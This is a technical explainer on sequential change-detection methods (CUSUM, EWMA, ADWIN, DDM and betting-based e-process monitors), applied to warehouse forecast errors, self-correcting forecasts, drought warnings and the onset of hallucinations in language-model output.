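Let γ be the average run length to false alarm that the analyst requires. Lorden proved that as γ grows, the smallest worst-case delay that any detector can achieve approaches

log γ / KL divergence

and that CUSUM achieves it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of Lorden's work, set out the argument. Think of CUSUM as a collection of simple tests, with a new one starting every day. Each test adds up log-likelihood ratios from its own first day and stops if its total reaches log γ. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio in each test has an expected value of 1 however long the test runs, so the probability that it ever reaches γ is at most 1/γ. Lorden showed that if the analyst starts such a test every day and acts on the first alarm from any of them, the average run length to false alarm is at least γ.

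When the distribution changes, the evidence in the test that starts that day grows at an average rate equal to the KL divergence. It must reach log γ to raise an alarm, which takes about log γ divided by the KL divergence days. The other tests can only make the alarm earlier. Lorden also proved the harder half of the result, that no other detector with the same run length has a shorter delay in the limit.

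Delay grows with the logarithm of the run length between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay when the chart is well matched to the shift. Raising h from 5 to about 7.3 makes false alarms at the warehouse ten times rarer and increases the average delay for the jump of 1 from 10.3 days to 14.9. But when the KL divergence is small, no threshold gives both rare false alarms and a short delay. Halme and Koivunen (2026) simulated a shift of 0.5 standard deviations in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* and found the predicted straight line when they plotted delay against the logarithm of the run length. Its slope is 8 observations per unit of log run length, compared with 2 for a shift of 1.

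Lorden's result concerns the limit of very long run lengths. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every required run length γ of at least 1. A CUSUM whose threshold gives a run length of exactly γ has the smallest worst-case delay, in Lorden's sense, of any detector that meets the requirement. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, gave another proof by showing that CUSUM is the best Bayesian rule for one particular random way of choosing the day of the change.

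The theorem requires independent observations, with a single known density f₀ before the change and a single known density f₁ from then on. The optimality is also specific to Lorden's measure. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting days instead of taking the largest. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation, it detected later changes faster than CUSUM, but CUSUM had the smaller delay in the worst case, when the change came at the first observation. A variant of Shiryaev–Roberts with a random starting value is preferable under Pollak's measure, where its worst-case delay comes arbitrarily close to the best possible as run lengths grow.

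### The delay at the warehouse

Siegmund's formula gives these averages for two charts with the same run length to false alarm, counting the day of the shift as day 1:

| Rise in mean demand (thousands) | KL divergence | Days to alarm, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | Days to alarm, k = 0.25 and h = 8.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 0 | 938 | 938 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 142 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 38 | 31 |
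| 1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

With the first chart, a jump of 1,000 orders a day goes undetected for about ten days, and the warehouse receives about 10,000 more orders than it planned for. The excess is about 8,000 orders for a jump of 2,000 and about 35,000 for a jump of 250. A smaller shift adds fewer unplanned orders each day, but it goes undetected for so much longer that the total is larger. If the harm from an error grows with its square, however, the largest shift does the most harm. The extra squared error before the alarm is about 16 for that shift and between 9 and 10 for the three smaller ones.

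For the jump of 1, Lorden's expression gives log(938)/0.5 = 13.7 days, which is more than the 10.3 days CUSUM takes. This is consistent with the theorem because the expression is only the leading term of the delay and omits a constant. In Siegmund's approximation, the delay for this chart is very close to 2 log γ − 3.4. The difference stays at about 3.4 days as γ grows, so it becomes negligible relative to the total delay. At a run length of a million days, the leading term is 27.6 days and the delay is 24.2.

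The omitted constant is larger for small shifts. At a run length of 938, the leading term for a rise of 0.25 is 219 days, but a CUSUM designed for that shift (k = 0.125) takes about 82 days. The expression is therefore not a lower bound on the delay at ordinary run lengths.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses the logarithm of the run length divided by the KL divergence as a "floor" on the delay. The study monitors text as a language model writes it and tries to raise an alarm soon after the first false or unsupported statement begins. It takes 33 measurements per token (a word or part of a word), with an estimated KL divergence of 3.5. For one false alarm per 100 tokens, the floor is log(100)/3.5 = 1.3 tokens. A run length of 100 is too short to take that figure literally, but the best detectors in the study needed 11 to 13 tokens, even counting only the cases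 they caught, so correcting the floor by a token or so would leave most of the gap.

### When the assumptions fail

CUSUM requires the analyst to guess the size of the shift in advance. Itkin gives a general expression for the effect of a wrong guess, in which a lower rate replaces the KL divergence in Lorden's formula. This rate is the information that the chosen score extracts. For normal errors it equals 2k(δ − k), which is highest at k = δ/2, where it matches the KL divergence. With k = 0.5 and a true shift of 2, the rate is 1.5 out of a possible 2, a modest loss. With a true shift of 0.5, the rate is zero because the average error only equals the allowance. The sum then has no upward drift, and an alarm depends on a chance run of large errors. With a shift of 0.25, the sum still drifts down after the change.

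When the true shift is well below the one assumed, the delay no longer grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer. Making false alarms ten times rarer on the k = 0.5 chart adds less than five days to the delay for a shift of 1, but it lengthens the delay for a shift of 0.25 from 142 days to about 507. It is safer to guess too low than too high. As the table shows, the chart with k = 0.25 detects the smallest shift 49 days sooner than the k = 0.5 chart, and it detects each of the larger ones less than two days later. Lorden also analysed a version that estimates the size of the shift along with its date, which avoids the guess but needs more computation and a somewhat higher threshold.

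An estimated baseline can do just as much harm. If the analyst estimates the normal average error from 100 days of records, that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. If it is 0.1 too low, ordinary errors look slightly too high, and the run length to false alarm drops from 938 days to about 415. If it is 0.1 too high, the run length rises to about 2,260 days. Underestimating the standard deviation of the errors by 10% also shortens the run length, to about 390 days. According to the textbook chapter, an estimation error at least that large occurs about one time in ten with a standard set of 25 small samples.

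The chapter recommends a method by Gandy and Kvaløy, who use resampled data to find limits wide enough that the true run length meets its target with 90% probability. They found that this slows detection only slightly. The warehouse numbers are broadly consistent with that finding. Raising h from 5 to 6 would restore a run length of 938 days if the baseline is 0.1 too low, and would add two days to the delay if the baseline is right. In *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, Mei (2006) fixes the delay for one given new distribution and then tries to make false alarms as rare as possible across all plausible baselines, rather than fixing the false-alarm rate under one assumed baseline.

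Autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's error to resemble the last, is probably the more common problem with forecasts. If the warehouse forecast seven days ahead, successive errors would share six days of the same surprises. Such errors come in runs, which can raise the CUSUM as a shift would. If each day's error has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous day's, and the correlation fades geometrically after that, the variance of long sums is 1.3/0.7 = 1.86 times that for independent errors. By a rough version of Siegmund's calculation, the standard chart's average time to a false alarm falls from 938 days to around 100.

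The usual remedy is to predict each error from the one before and run the CUSUM on the residuals. This restores the run length but also removes part of the signal. From the second day after the jump, yesterday's high error raises the prediction for today's, so the shift of 1 shrinks to 0.7. At the old run length, the average delay is then about 16 days instead of 10. No threshold restores both the old delay and the old run length, because correlated errors contain less information about their mean than independent errors do.

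Heavy tails cause false alarms in another way. With normal errors, a single day almost never takes the sum from zero past 5, because that requires an error above 5.5. If the errors instead follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, an error above 5.5 occurs about once in 800 days. Single outliers alone would then cause false alarms almost as often as false alarms of any kind occurred with normal errors. Smaller outliers would cause more when the sum was already high.

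The likelihood ratio itself suggests the cure. For these heavy-tailed errors and a shift of 1, it is

ℓ(e) = 2 log [(1 + e²) / (1 + (e − 1)²)]

An error of 2 contributes 1.8, but an error of 6 contributes only 0.7, because an error that extreme is nearly as unlikely after the shift as before it. Under the normal formula, it would contribute 5.5. An analyst who doesn't trust any particular distribution can get much of the benefit by capping errors at, say, 3 before adding them, so that one day contributes at most 2.5.

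A CUSUM can be slow to raise an alarm when it assumes the wrong distribution for many measurements at once. In Itkin's study, a CUSUM that treated the 33 measurements as independent and normal took 41 tokens to detect the start of a false statement, while a neural network that had learned a score from labelled examples took 11 to 13. Most of the network's advantage over simpler methods came from a better score for each token, and only about a quarter came from accumulating evidence.

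Another assumption, that the change is permanent, also doesn't hold in the same study. The false passages last about 11 tokens on average, about as long as the best detectors need, and at this false-alarm rate every detector caught fewer than a third of them at the onset. Many passages probably ended before enough evidence had built up. A sales promotion that raised the warehouse's demand by 1,000 orders a day for five days would add only about 2.5 to the CUSUM on average, half of what an alarm requires.

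### Shewhart and EWMA charts

CUSUM's main rivals differ in how much of the past they use. The Shewhart chart uses only the latest observation, so it is slow to catch the jump of 1. However, Xie and colleagues note that it maximises the probability of an alarm on the day of the change, for a given false-alarm rate. For a shift of three standard deviations, the textbook chapter gives an average delay of 2.0 observations for the Shewhart chart and 2.6 for a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Some analysts run the two charts together to catch both large and small shifts, but this causes more false alarms.

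The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, is a compromise. It tracks

z_t = λe_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

and raises an alarm when z_t moves too far from zero. A small λ gives it a long memory, while λ = 1 turns it into a Shewhart chart. With λ = 0.2 and limits that settle at about ±0.98, its run length to false alarm is 465 observations, the same as for the two-sided CUSUM. The delays are almost the same too: 40 observations for a shift of 0.5, where CUSUM takes 38, and 10.4 for both charts at a shift of 1. For independent normal errors, there is little reason to prefer one to the other on speed.

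After the warehouse rebuilds its model, the analyst can restart the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero, so that it raises an alarm sooner if the rebuild did not work. According to the textbook chapter, this head start cuts the average delay for a shift of 1 from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average run length before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. The EWMA's advantage is that z_t estimates the current average error, so the warehouse could add it to the next forecast without waiting for an alarm.

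## Monitoring forecast errors when the forecast corrects itself

When a forecast adjusts to its own recent errors, a detector is less necessary, but there is also less evidence of a shift for it to detect. The CUSUM raises its alarm about ten days after the jump on day 100 because the warehouse's forecast errors stay high throughout that time. If the forecast rose to meet the new demand on day 101, only one error would reflect the full jump. Many ordinary forecasting methods adjust this way without an added correction because yesterday's outcome is one of their inputs.

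### Why monitor errors at all

The jump is easier to see in the forecast errors than in the orders themselves, because the forecasting model already accounts for differences between weekdays. Suppose those differences give daily orders a standard deviation of 2 thousand, on top of the 1 thousand that no model can predict. The orders then have a standard deviation of about 2.2 thousand, so the jump of 1 thousand is only 0.45 standard deviations, and the KL divergence is 0.1 a day instead of 0.5 for the errors. Even 0.1 is optimistic, because weekdays come in a fixed order and a run of busy days would push the detector's sum up every week.

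Grundy and colleagues work out when this is valid. The forecast may be biased before the change, as long as the bias is constant. Their version of the CUSUM adds up the new errors, subtracts the total expected from the average error in the training period, and raises an alarm when the result has moved too far from any of its earlier values. A forecast that was always 200 orders too low would therefore not cause an alarm if it stayed that way. The mean error must also settle at a different value after the change, which rules out forecasts that adapt completely.

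A change in variance need not move the mean error, so they run a second detector on the squared errors, measured around their old average. The expected squared error rises by

new variance − old variance + (change in mean error)²

The jump of 1 raises the mean squared error from 1 to 2, and so would an increase in the standard deviation from 1 to 1.41 with no change in mean. The two can't be told apart from an alarm on the squared errors alone, but the first detector reacts only to the change in mean.

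The main alternative to monitoring the errors is to fit one model to the data before each possible change date and another to the data after it, then test whether the two models fit much better than one. The second model needs at least as many observations as it has parameters, so with daily data and a yearly season, the test can't begin until a full year after the change. Monitoring the errors avoids this wait because it can show that the old model no longer fits without a model of the new process.

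Grundy and colleagues simulated seasonal series whose mean, trend or autoregressive coefficient changed, and found that monitoring the forecast errors worked better than monitoring the raw data. They then applied the method to emergency hospital admissions for gallstones in England's National Health Service, where the alarms came two and four months after the change. A method that fitted a new seasonal model would have needed at least 24 months of data after the change. The method was also successful on parcel volumes at Royal Mail, which helped fund the research.

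### Forecast recovery

Now suppose that busy days at the warehouse tend to follow busy days, and that the forecast uses this. A first-order autoregressive forecast takes the normal level of orders for the day and adds a fraction φ of yesterday's departure from normal:

forecast = normal level + φ × (yesterday's orders − yesterday's normal level)

Let φ be 0.8 and the errors before the jump again be independent with standard deviation 1. The jump appears at full size only on day 100, as it did when the analyst predicted each error from the one before. From day 101 the forecast includes 0.8 of the previous day's excess, and the mean error drops to 0.2, which statisticians call forecast recovery. In general, a shift of δ leaves a mean error of δ(1 − φ) from the second day onwards.

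By Siegmund's formula, the standard chart (k = 0.5, h = 5) takes about 200 days on average to detect a mean error of 0.2, compared with about 10 days for the full shift. The average delay is 38 days with φ = 0.5 and about 415 days with φ = 0.9. The full-size error on the first day shortens these delays by a day or two at most. False alarms come every 938 days on average, so at φ = 0.9 the average delay in detecting a real jump is a little under half the average time between false alarms.

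A chart redesigned for a shift of 0.2, with k = 0.1, is faster but still takes about 109 days to detect it at the same run length to false alarm. Monitoring the raw orders instead doesn't help, because an analyst who knows the model can compute either the orders or the errors from the other, so both contain the same information. After the first day, each observation gives a KL divergence of 0.02, a twenty-fifth of the original 0.5, because a few busy weeks are weak evidence of a change in the normal level when long busy spells are normal for the business.

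All this assumes that demand moves to its new level at once. If a new customer instead added 1,000 orders each day on top of what carried over from the day before, demand would climb gradually until it was 5,000 above normal. The forecast would leave out the new 1,000 every day, so the mean error would stay at 1 and the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about ten days, as before. How much of a shift appears in the errors of an autoregressive forecast therefore depends on how the shift enters the process, as well as on φ.

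### Exponential smoothing and the evidence that runs out

Autoregressive forecasts recover partly from a shift, while exponential smoothing, a standard method for forecasting demand, recovers completely. In exponential smoothing, each new forecast equals the previous one plus a fraction *a* of the latest error.

Let g_s be the gap between the new mean of the series and the average forecast on the s-th day after a jump, counting the day of the jump as s = 1. The forecast has not moved yet on that day, so g₁ = δ. The average error on day s is g_s, and the forecast then moves by a times that amount, so

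g_{s+1} = g_s − a·g_s = (1 − a)·g_s

and therefore the mean error on day s is δ(1 − a)^(s−1). Added up over all days, the mean errors come to δ/a. The proposition on exponential smoothing in the preprint by Grundy and colleagues has a minus sign in its last bracket where there should be a plus. With that corrected, it gives the same result.

For the warehouse, take δ = 1 and a = 0.3. The last column shows the CUSUM, with k = 0.5, if every error were exactly equal to its mean:

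| Day | Mean error | CUSUM of the mean errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 102 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 103 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 104 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 105 | 0.17 | 0 |

The sum peaks at 0.7, and the alarm threshold is 5, so random variation would have to add the remaining 4.3 within a few days to trigger an alarm. The jump would have to be about 2,700 orders a day for the mean errors alone to reach the threshold.

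A cleverer detector could weight each error by its expected size, but it would run into the same limit. If the errors are independent with standard deviation 1, the average evidence from day s is half the square of that day's mean error. Over all future days, this adds up to

½ × (1 + 0.49 + 0.24 + …) = ½ × 1/(1 − 0.49) = 0.98

By Lorden's argument, a test must accumulate log γ of evidence, which is 6.8 for a run length of 938 days. When the forecast corrects itself, the jump provides only about a seventh of that, however long the analyst waits. An analyst who hasn't noticed the jump within a week or so will probably never notice it from these errors. With the fixed forecast, evidence kept accumulating, so an alarm had to come eventually.

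But with the self-correcting forecast, the jump produces only about 3,300 unplanned orders in total, compared with about 10,000 with the fixed forecast before its CUSUM alarm.

### Choosing a chart for a short window

Quality engineers met the problem early because many factory measurements are autocorrelated and the usual advice was to chart the errors of a time-series forecast. Dyer, Adams and Conerly (2002), in *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts*, compared charts on a wider family of forecasts, which also subtract a fraction θ of yesterday's forecast error. After a shift of c, the mean error k observations after the first shifted one is

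c × [1 − (φ − θ)(1 − θ^k)/(1 − θ)]

Setting θ = 0 gives the autoregressive result. Letting φ approach 1 with θ = 1 − a gives the exponential smoothing result, which is a check on the derivation above.

They set every chart to one false alarm per 300 observations and simulated each case 10,000 times. For a shift of one standard deviation of the forecast errors, the average numbers of observations to an alarm included:

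| φ | θ | Mean errors after the shift | Shewhart chart | EWMA chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.475 | 0 | 1, then 0.53 | 119 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1, then 0.05 | 290 | 194 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1, 0.95, 0.91, falling slowly to 0.50 | 115 | 15 |
| 0.95 | −0.90 | 1, −0.85, 0.82, −0.68, shrinking to 0.03 | 270 | 227 |

The first and third forecasts end up with nearly the same mean error, but the EWMA detects the shift sooner in the third because its errors take dozens of observations to shrink. In the last row the errors also stay large for a while, but they alternate in sign and cancel when the EWMA averages them.

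When φ is negative, so that high values tend to follow low ones, the forecast moves the wrong way after a shift instead of recovering. With φ = −0.95, the mean error nearly doubles. Dyer and colleagues found that for most of these models the lasting mean error is close to (1.04 − 1.02ρ) times the shift, where ρ is the correlation between successive observations. An analyst can therefore estimate in advance how much of a shift will remain visible.

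Averages are a poor summary of these delays. Suppose demand jumps by 3 and the forecast has φ = 0.8. A Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations raises an alarm on the first day half the time. If it doesn't, the shift in the errors shrinks to 0.6, the daily chance of an alarm falls to about 0.8%, and the analyst waits another 120 days on average. The overall average is about 60 days, but few actual delays are close to that. The standard CUSUM takes roughly 20 days on average but has less than a 1% chance of raising an alarm on the first day.

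Dyer and colleagues therefore report the share of alarms at each of the first seven observations, as well as averages and medians. They favour running a Shewhart chart and an EWMA together as a compromise. Dyer and Adams later proposed another design, the reverse moving average chart. Both approaches are limited to the evidence in the errors, so when the shift is moderate and the forecast recovers strongly, the choice of what to monitor matters more than the choice of chart.

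### Watching the corrections, the squares or a frozen copy

In exponential smoothing, each correction is the error times the smoothing constant a, so the corrections since any day add up to how far the forecast has moved since then. After the jump, this total averages close to 1 and stays there, even though the errors return to zero. The analyst can therefore monitor how far the forecast has moved from its level at the last review.

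Whether this works depends on how much the forecast normally moves. If normal demand varies independently from day to day around a steady level, the smoothed forecast has a standard deviation of 0.42 with a = 0.3. The jump permanently shifts the forecast by 2.4 times that amount. Under these assumptions, the smoothed forecast is the quantity an EWMA chart tracks, so that chart's limits apply.

But exponential smoothing is the best method when the level wanders, and its errors are independent in that same case. With a = 0.3 and errors of standard deviation 1, the forecast then moves by about 0.3 on a typical day and by about 1 over eleven days. A jump of 1 hardly warrants an alarm, because the level ordinarily moves that far in those eleven days.

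Monitoring squared errors adds little for detecting a jump in the mean, because with exponential smoothing the extra squared error totals only about 2, while a single day's squared error has a standard deviation of 1.4. Squared errors are more useful for detecting changes that the forecast does not correct. If the standard deviation of the errors rises from 1 to 1.5, smoothing the level does not reduce it, and the mean squared error stays at 2.25. Errors that alternate in sign also don't cancel when squared.

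The most direct remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the old forecast running alongside the live one and monitor the copy's errors. At the warehouse, these errors have a mean of 1 for as long as the higher demand lasts, and the CUSUM delay returns to about ten days. The copy must not use recent outcomes as inputs, even if its coefficients are fixed. The autoregressive forecast has fixed coefficients and still recovers, because yesterday's orders are among its inputs. If the level normally wanders, the copy's errors will drift away from zero even without an unusual event. The analyst needs to decide how old the copy may become before replacing it.

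### When a missed alarm does no harm

Grundy and colleagues argue that an alarm is undesirable if a model fully adjusts to a change, because the forecasts are still good. The errors in forecasts of the next day's orders support this argument. The autoregressive forecast with φ = 0.8 has a mean squared error of 1.04 after the jump instead of 1, and the error of exponential smoothing is almost back to normal within ten days.

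However, the warehouse may also use its model to plan a week ahead. The autoregressive forecast for seven days ahead includes only 0.8⁷ = 0.21 of today's excess, because the model's forecasts return toward the old normal level. Its mean error is therefore 0.79, which adds 24% to its mean squared error, compared with 4% for the one-day forecast. A monitor that tracks only one-day errors will miss most of this bias. Exponential smoothing avoids this problem once it has recovered, because it forecasts the same level for every future day.

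The cause of a shift can matter even when the forecasts are accurate. If a faulty scanner starts to count some orders twice, an adaptive forecast soon predicts the wrong counts accurately, and its errors are too small to reveal the fault. Sometimes people need to know about the change itself. A model can forecast tomorrow's rain well at the start of a drought, since "probably dry" is usually right, but a reservoir manager needs to know that a drought has begun.

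Foo and Chang (2026), in *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore run a CUSUM on reconstruction errors instead of forecast errors. Their rainfall model carries a hidden state, 32 numbers that summarise recent weather, from one day to the next. A second small network tries to reconstruct yesterday's hidden state from today's, and the CUSUM monitors the size of its error. Training also penalises this error, but the mean squared error of the rainfall forecasts stayed within 2% of a standard network's in all four regions tested. The weather varies less in a drought, which makes the hidden state easier to reconstruct, so the detector looks for a fall in the reconstruction error.

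The reconstruction errors are skewed and autocorrelated, so Foo and Chang set the alarm threshold by simulation. With k = 0.5 and a target of one false alarm per 500 days, the threshold was about 22.5. Siegmund's formula for independent normal data gives a threshold of about 4.4, which would have caused far more false alarms than intended.

The hidden-state detector was compared with a CUSUM on 90-day rainfall totals in one historical drought per region, with both set to one false alarm per year. The detector's median alarm came 140 days earlier in Texas, 50 days earlier in Germany and 13 days earlier in Turkey, but 17 days later in Taiwan. In simulated droughts with a known start, its average delay was 65 days, compared with 119 for the CUSUM, but its false-alarm ratio was higher (0.20 against 0.11). For the onset of heavy rain, a CUSUM on daily rainfall caught 95% of cases within about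 three days, while the hidden-state detector caught only 14%.

The results show that a forecasting model can contain early evidence of a drought, but not how much the hidden state contributes. A 90-day total is inherently slow to respond, and Foo and Chang did not compare their detector with a CUSUM on the model's own forecast errors.

### Models that adapt and monitor themselves

Large pretrained forecasting models now often come with an adapter, a small component that corrects their forecasts as outcomes arrive. Machine-learning researchers call this test-time adaptation. Since the adapter already computes errors, a detector could use the same errors to intervene when adaptation goes wrong. In *The Premise Is the Problem* (October 2026), Han, Li and colleagues tested this design on three frozen models and five public data streams, including electricity use, road traffic and weather.

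The models forecast 96 steps ahead, and the adapter learns a slope and an intercept for each step. For each forecast, the detector adds up the squared errors over the 96 steps, scaled by their estimated variance, and checks whether this score is unusually high compared with past scores. It then updates a running measure of evidence. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, the standard version of this measure has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the alarm level.

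The detector raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs on data with no added disturbance. A main reason is that successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so one surprising value raises 96 scores in a row. Han and colleagues isolated this effect with artificial data in which nothing changed and the detector used the true parameters. When each forecast had its own outcomes, 2 or 3 of 60 runs reached the alarm level, in line with the 5% limit, compared with 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped.

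Using only every 96th score removed the overlap and restored the guarantee in the artificial case. On the real streams, it cut the share of runs that reached the alarm level from about 65% to about 4%, but new evidence then arrived only once every 96 steps. A second problem was that the scores crept upwards while the adapter was still learning to estimate the noise. On another artificial stream, this alone caused alarms in every run.

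False alarms also occurred without the adapter. When Han and colleagues scored the frozen models' errors, with the scale fixed in advance, all 45 runs still reached the alarm level. On four of the five streams, the errors were dependent before any adaptation.

Han and colleagues found that adaptation did hide real changes. They introduced a sustained change and gave a detector 960 steps to find it. The detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the frozen models' errors, and in none of the matching runs without the change. It raised no alarm in any of the 45 runs when it monitored the adapter's errors, because the adapter had adjusted to the change within 96 steps. This is another case of forecast recovery, and monitoring a frozen copy is the remedy. The experiment may somewhat overstate the frozen copy's advantage because every run replayed stored forecasts. In practice,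 a frozen model would receive the changed data as input, and its forecasts might partly recover too.

Those missed alarms were largely harmless on four of the five streams. With outcomes arriving only as they would in practice, the adapter's error after the change was 16% to 73% of the frozen model's on those four streams, but twice to 323 times the frozen model's on the weather stream. Under the same feedback conditions but without an added change, the adapter did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons. The absence of an alarm on the adapter's errors is therefore not evidence that the adapter has improved the forecasts, and checking for improvement also requires the frozen copy.

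The response to an alarm could do more damage than the disturbance that triggered it. After a three-step disturbance in the weather stream, the alarm response made the forecasts diverge for two of the three models when the adapter received all 96 outcomes immediately, which is impossible in practice. This happened mainly because the response reset the adapter's confidence in what it had learned, so the adapter adjusted too strongly to the next few errors. Across 450 runs with immediate outcomes, the forecasts diverged 60 times with the full response and once without the reset. With realistic delays, they diverged only twice with the full response, but it still had the largest errors on the weather stream of the four main versions tested.

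## Detectors that control false alarms without known distributions

The warehouse's CUSUM thresholds come from a formula for independent normal errors. An analyst who doubts that formula might instead run an ordinary significance test every morning, at the 5% level, of whether the average error so far differs from zero. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the analyst will act on the first alarm. Even if demand never changes, the chance of at least one alarm is about 37% within 100 days and 53% within 1,000, and it approaches 100% as testing continues. If each test uses only new data, the chance rises faster and reaches about 50% by day 14. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a year of daily calibration checks at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm.

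### A cap on the chance of any false alarm

A long average run length makes false alarms infrequent, but over a long enough period one is still almost certain. The standard chart (k = 0.5, h = 5) has an average run length of 938 days, which gives it a 98% chance of a false alarm within ten years. A stronger guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to, for example, 5%.

This guarantee costs delay, and Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, work out how much. They consider a detector that runs for T observations and must keep its chance of a false alarm over that whole horizon below δ. Their measure of delay is latency, the number of observations within which the detector catches a change with a stated probability, such as 95%. For long horizons, no detector can have a latency much below

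[log T + log(1/δ)] / K

where K is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio after the change. K is 1 for the warehouse's jump, so with δ = 0.05 the expression comes to about 11 days for a horizon of ten years.

By Siegmund's formula, keeping a CUSUM's chance of a false alarm to 5% over ten years requires raising the threshold from 5 to 9.3, which increases the average detection delay from 10.3 days to 19. For a horizon of a hundred years, the delay is 24 days. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, as it does with the run length in Lorden's result.

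If nobody knows how long the monitoring will last, the threshold has to keep rising. Huang and Veeravalli set it on day n at

log(ζ(r) nʳ / δ)

where r is any number above 1 and ζ(r) = 1 + 1/2ʳ + 1/3ʳ + … While nothing has changed, the CUSUM has at most a δ/(ζ(r) nʳ) chance of being above this level on day n, and these chances add up to δ over all days. With r = 1.5 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 10.9 on day 100 and 16.3 after ten years. The average delay for the warehouse's jump would be about 23 days at first and 33 days after ten years.

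All these figures assume known distributions. Huang and Veeravalli also analyse a detector that requires only a limit on how heavy the tails are. It compares the averages before and after every possible change date. For a jump of 1 at the warehouse and a horizon of ten years, their theorem requires 1,057 days of stable data and then guarantees detection within another 1,057 days, with 95% probability. That delay is the worst case. If the jump came on day 3,000, a rough calculation gives a delay of about 135 days, still about four times as long as with known distributions.

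### ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley

Most detectors in machine-learning software offer neither guarantee for a whole stream of data. ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent values, such as forecast errors. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares the two averages each time. If they differ by more than chance would explain, given the sizes of the parts, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. If the allowed difference were four standard errors and the window held 99 days of old errors, ADWIN would need about 19 days of new ones to detect the warehouse's jump. Farran notes that ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm within one window, but that the number of implicit tests grows without bound as the stream continues.

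DDM, the drift detection method described by Gama, Medas and colleagues in *Learning with Drift Detection*, monitors how often a model makes mistakes. It assumes that a learning model's error rate should fall or stay level while the data distribution stays the same. After i predictions with an error rate p, the standard deviation of that rate is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). DDM records the values p_min and s_min at the point where p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares a change at p_min + 3s_min. The model then retrains on only the data since the warning. If the error rate falls back before reaching the higher threshold, DDM treats the warning as false.

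In one simulated task whose rule reversed partway through, a neural network finished with a 49% error rate without DDM and 2% with it. On Australian electricity prices, a decision tree that used DDM to choose its training data had a 10.4% error rate on the final day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. No other starting week for the training data would have given a lower error rate.

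But DDM's error rate is an average over all predictions since the last change, so DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period. Suppose the warehouse counts each day outside its 90% interval as a mistake, and the mistake rate rises from 10% to 26% on day 100. If mistakes occurred at exactly these rates, DDM would declare a change about 60 days later. If the rise came after 1,000 stable days instead, DDM would take about 130 days.

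Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, show that the Page-Hinkley test is mathematically equivalent to CUSUM. Quality engineers cite Page for the method, while machine-learning researchers usually call it the Page-Hinkley test. Engineers fix the normal mean from a preliminary set of data, but machine-learning software usually uses the average of all the data so far, which moves towards the new level after a change. Franck and colleagues also found little or no discussion of how much the data normally vary, which is needed to interpret a threshold.

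For example, *skmultiflow.drift_detection.PageHinkley*, from the Python data-stream library scikit-multiflow, has a default allowance of 0.005 and a default threshold of 50, both in the units of the data. With these defaults, the detector takes about two months to detect the jump if the warehouse records its errors in thousands of orders. If the warehouse records the same errors in single orders, a typical error is 1,000, so the detector will usually raise a false alarm as soon as it can.

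### Betting on ranks

PITMonitor, which Farran introduced in March 2026, caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm without assuming any particular distribution. It computes each outcome's PIT and ranks it among all the PITs so far. If the PITs are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, the newest is equally likely to take any rank, whatever that distribution is. After the warehouse's jump, outcomes tend to exceed their forecasts, so high ranks become too common.

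A simple bet can turn those ranks into evidence. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and each day divides it between the upper and lower halves of the ranking, betting on where the new PIT will fall. The money on the correct half doubles, and the rest is lost. Putting 70% on the upper half multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 if the PIT ranks there and by 0.6 if it doesn't. While nothing has changed, both halves are equally likely, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. Just after the jump, 84% of new PITs land in the upper half, and a gambler who puts 84% of the money there sees it grow by about 29% a day.

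The gambler's money is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that rarely grows large if nothing has changed. Ville's inequality makes this precise. If the money starts at 1, never becomes negative, and is never expected to grow from one day to the next, then

P(it ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Lorden's argument relied on the same bound for likelihood ratios. The bound holds because the gambler's expected money cannot exceed 1, even if the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts.

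PITMonitor refines the bet by dividing the ranks into 100 bins and staking money on each in proportion to how often past ranks fell there. It also has to deal with the unknown date of the change, because a gambler who began on day 1 might have lost most of the money by day 100. PITMonitor therefore divides one unit among gamblers who start on different days, with a share of w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) for the one who starts on day t. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality applies to the total, M. If e_t is the day's multiplier, the update is

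M_t = e_t × (M_{t−1} + w_t), starting from M₀ = 0

and PITMonitor raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α.

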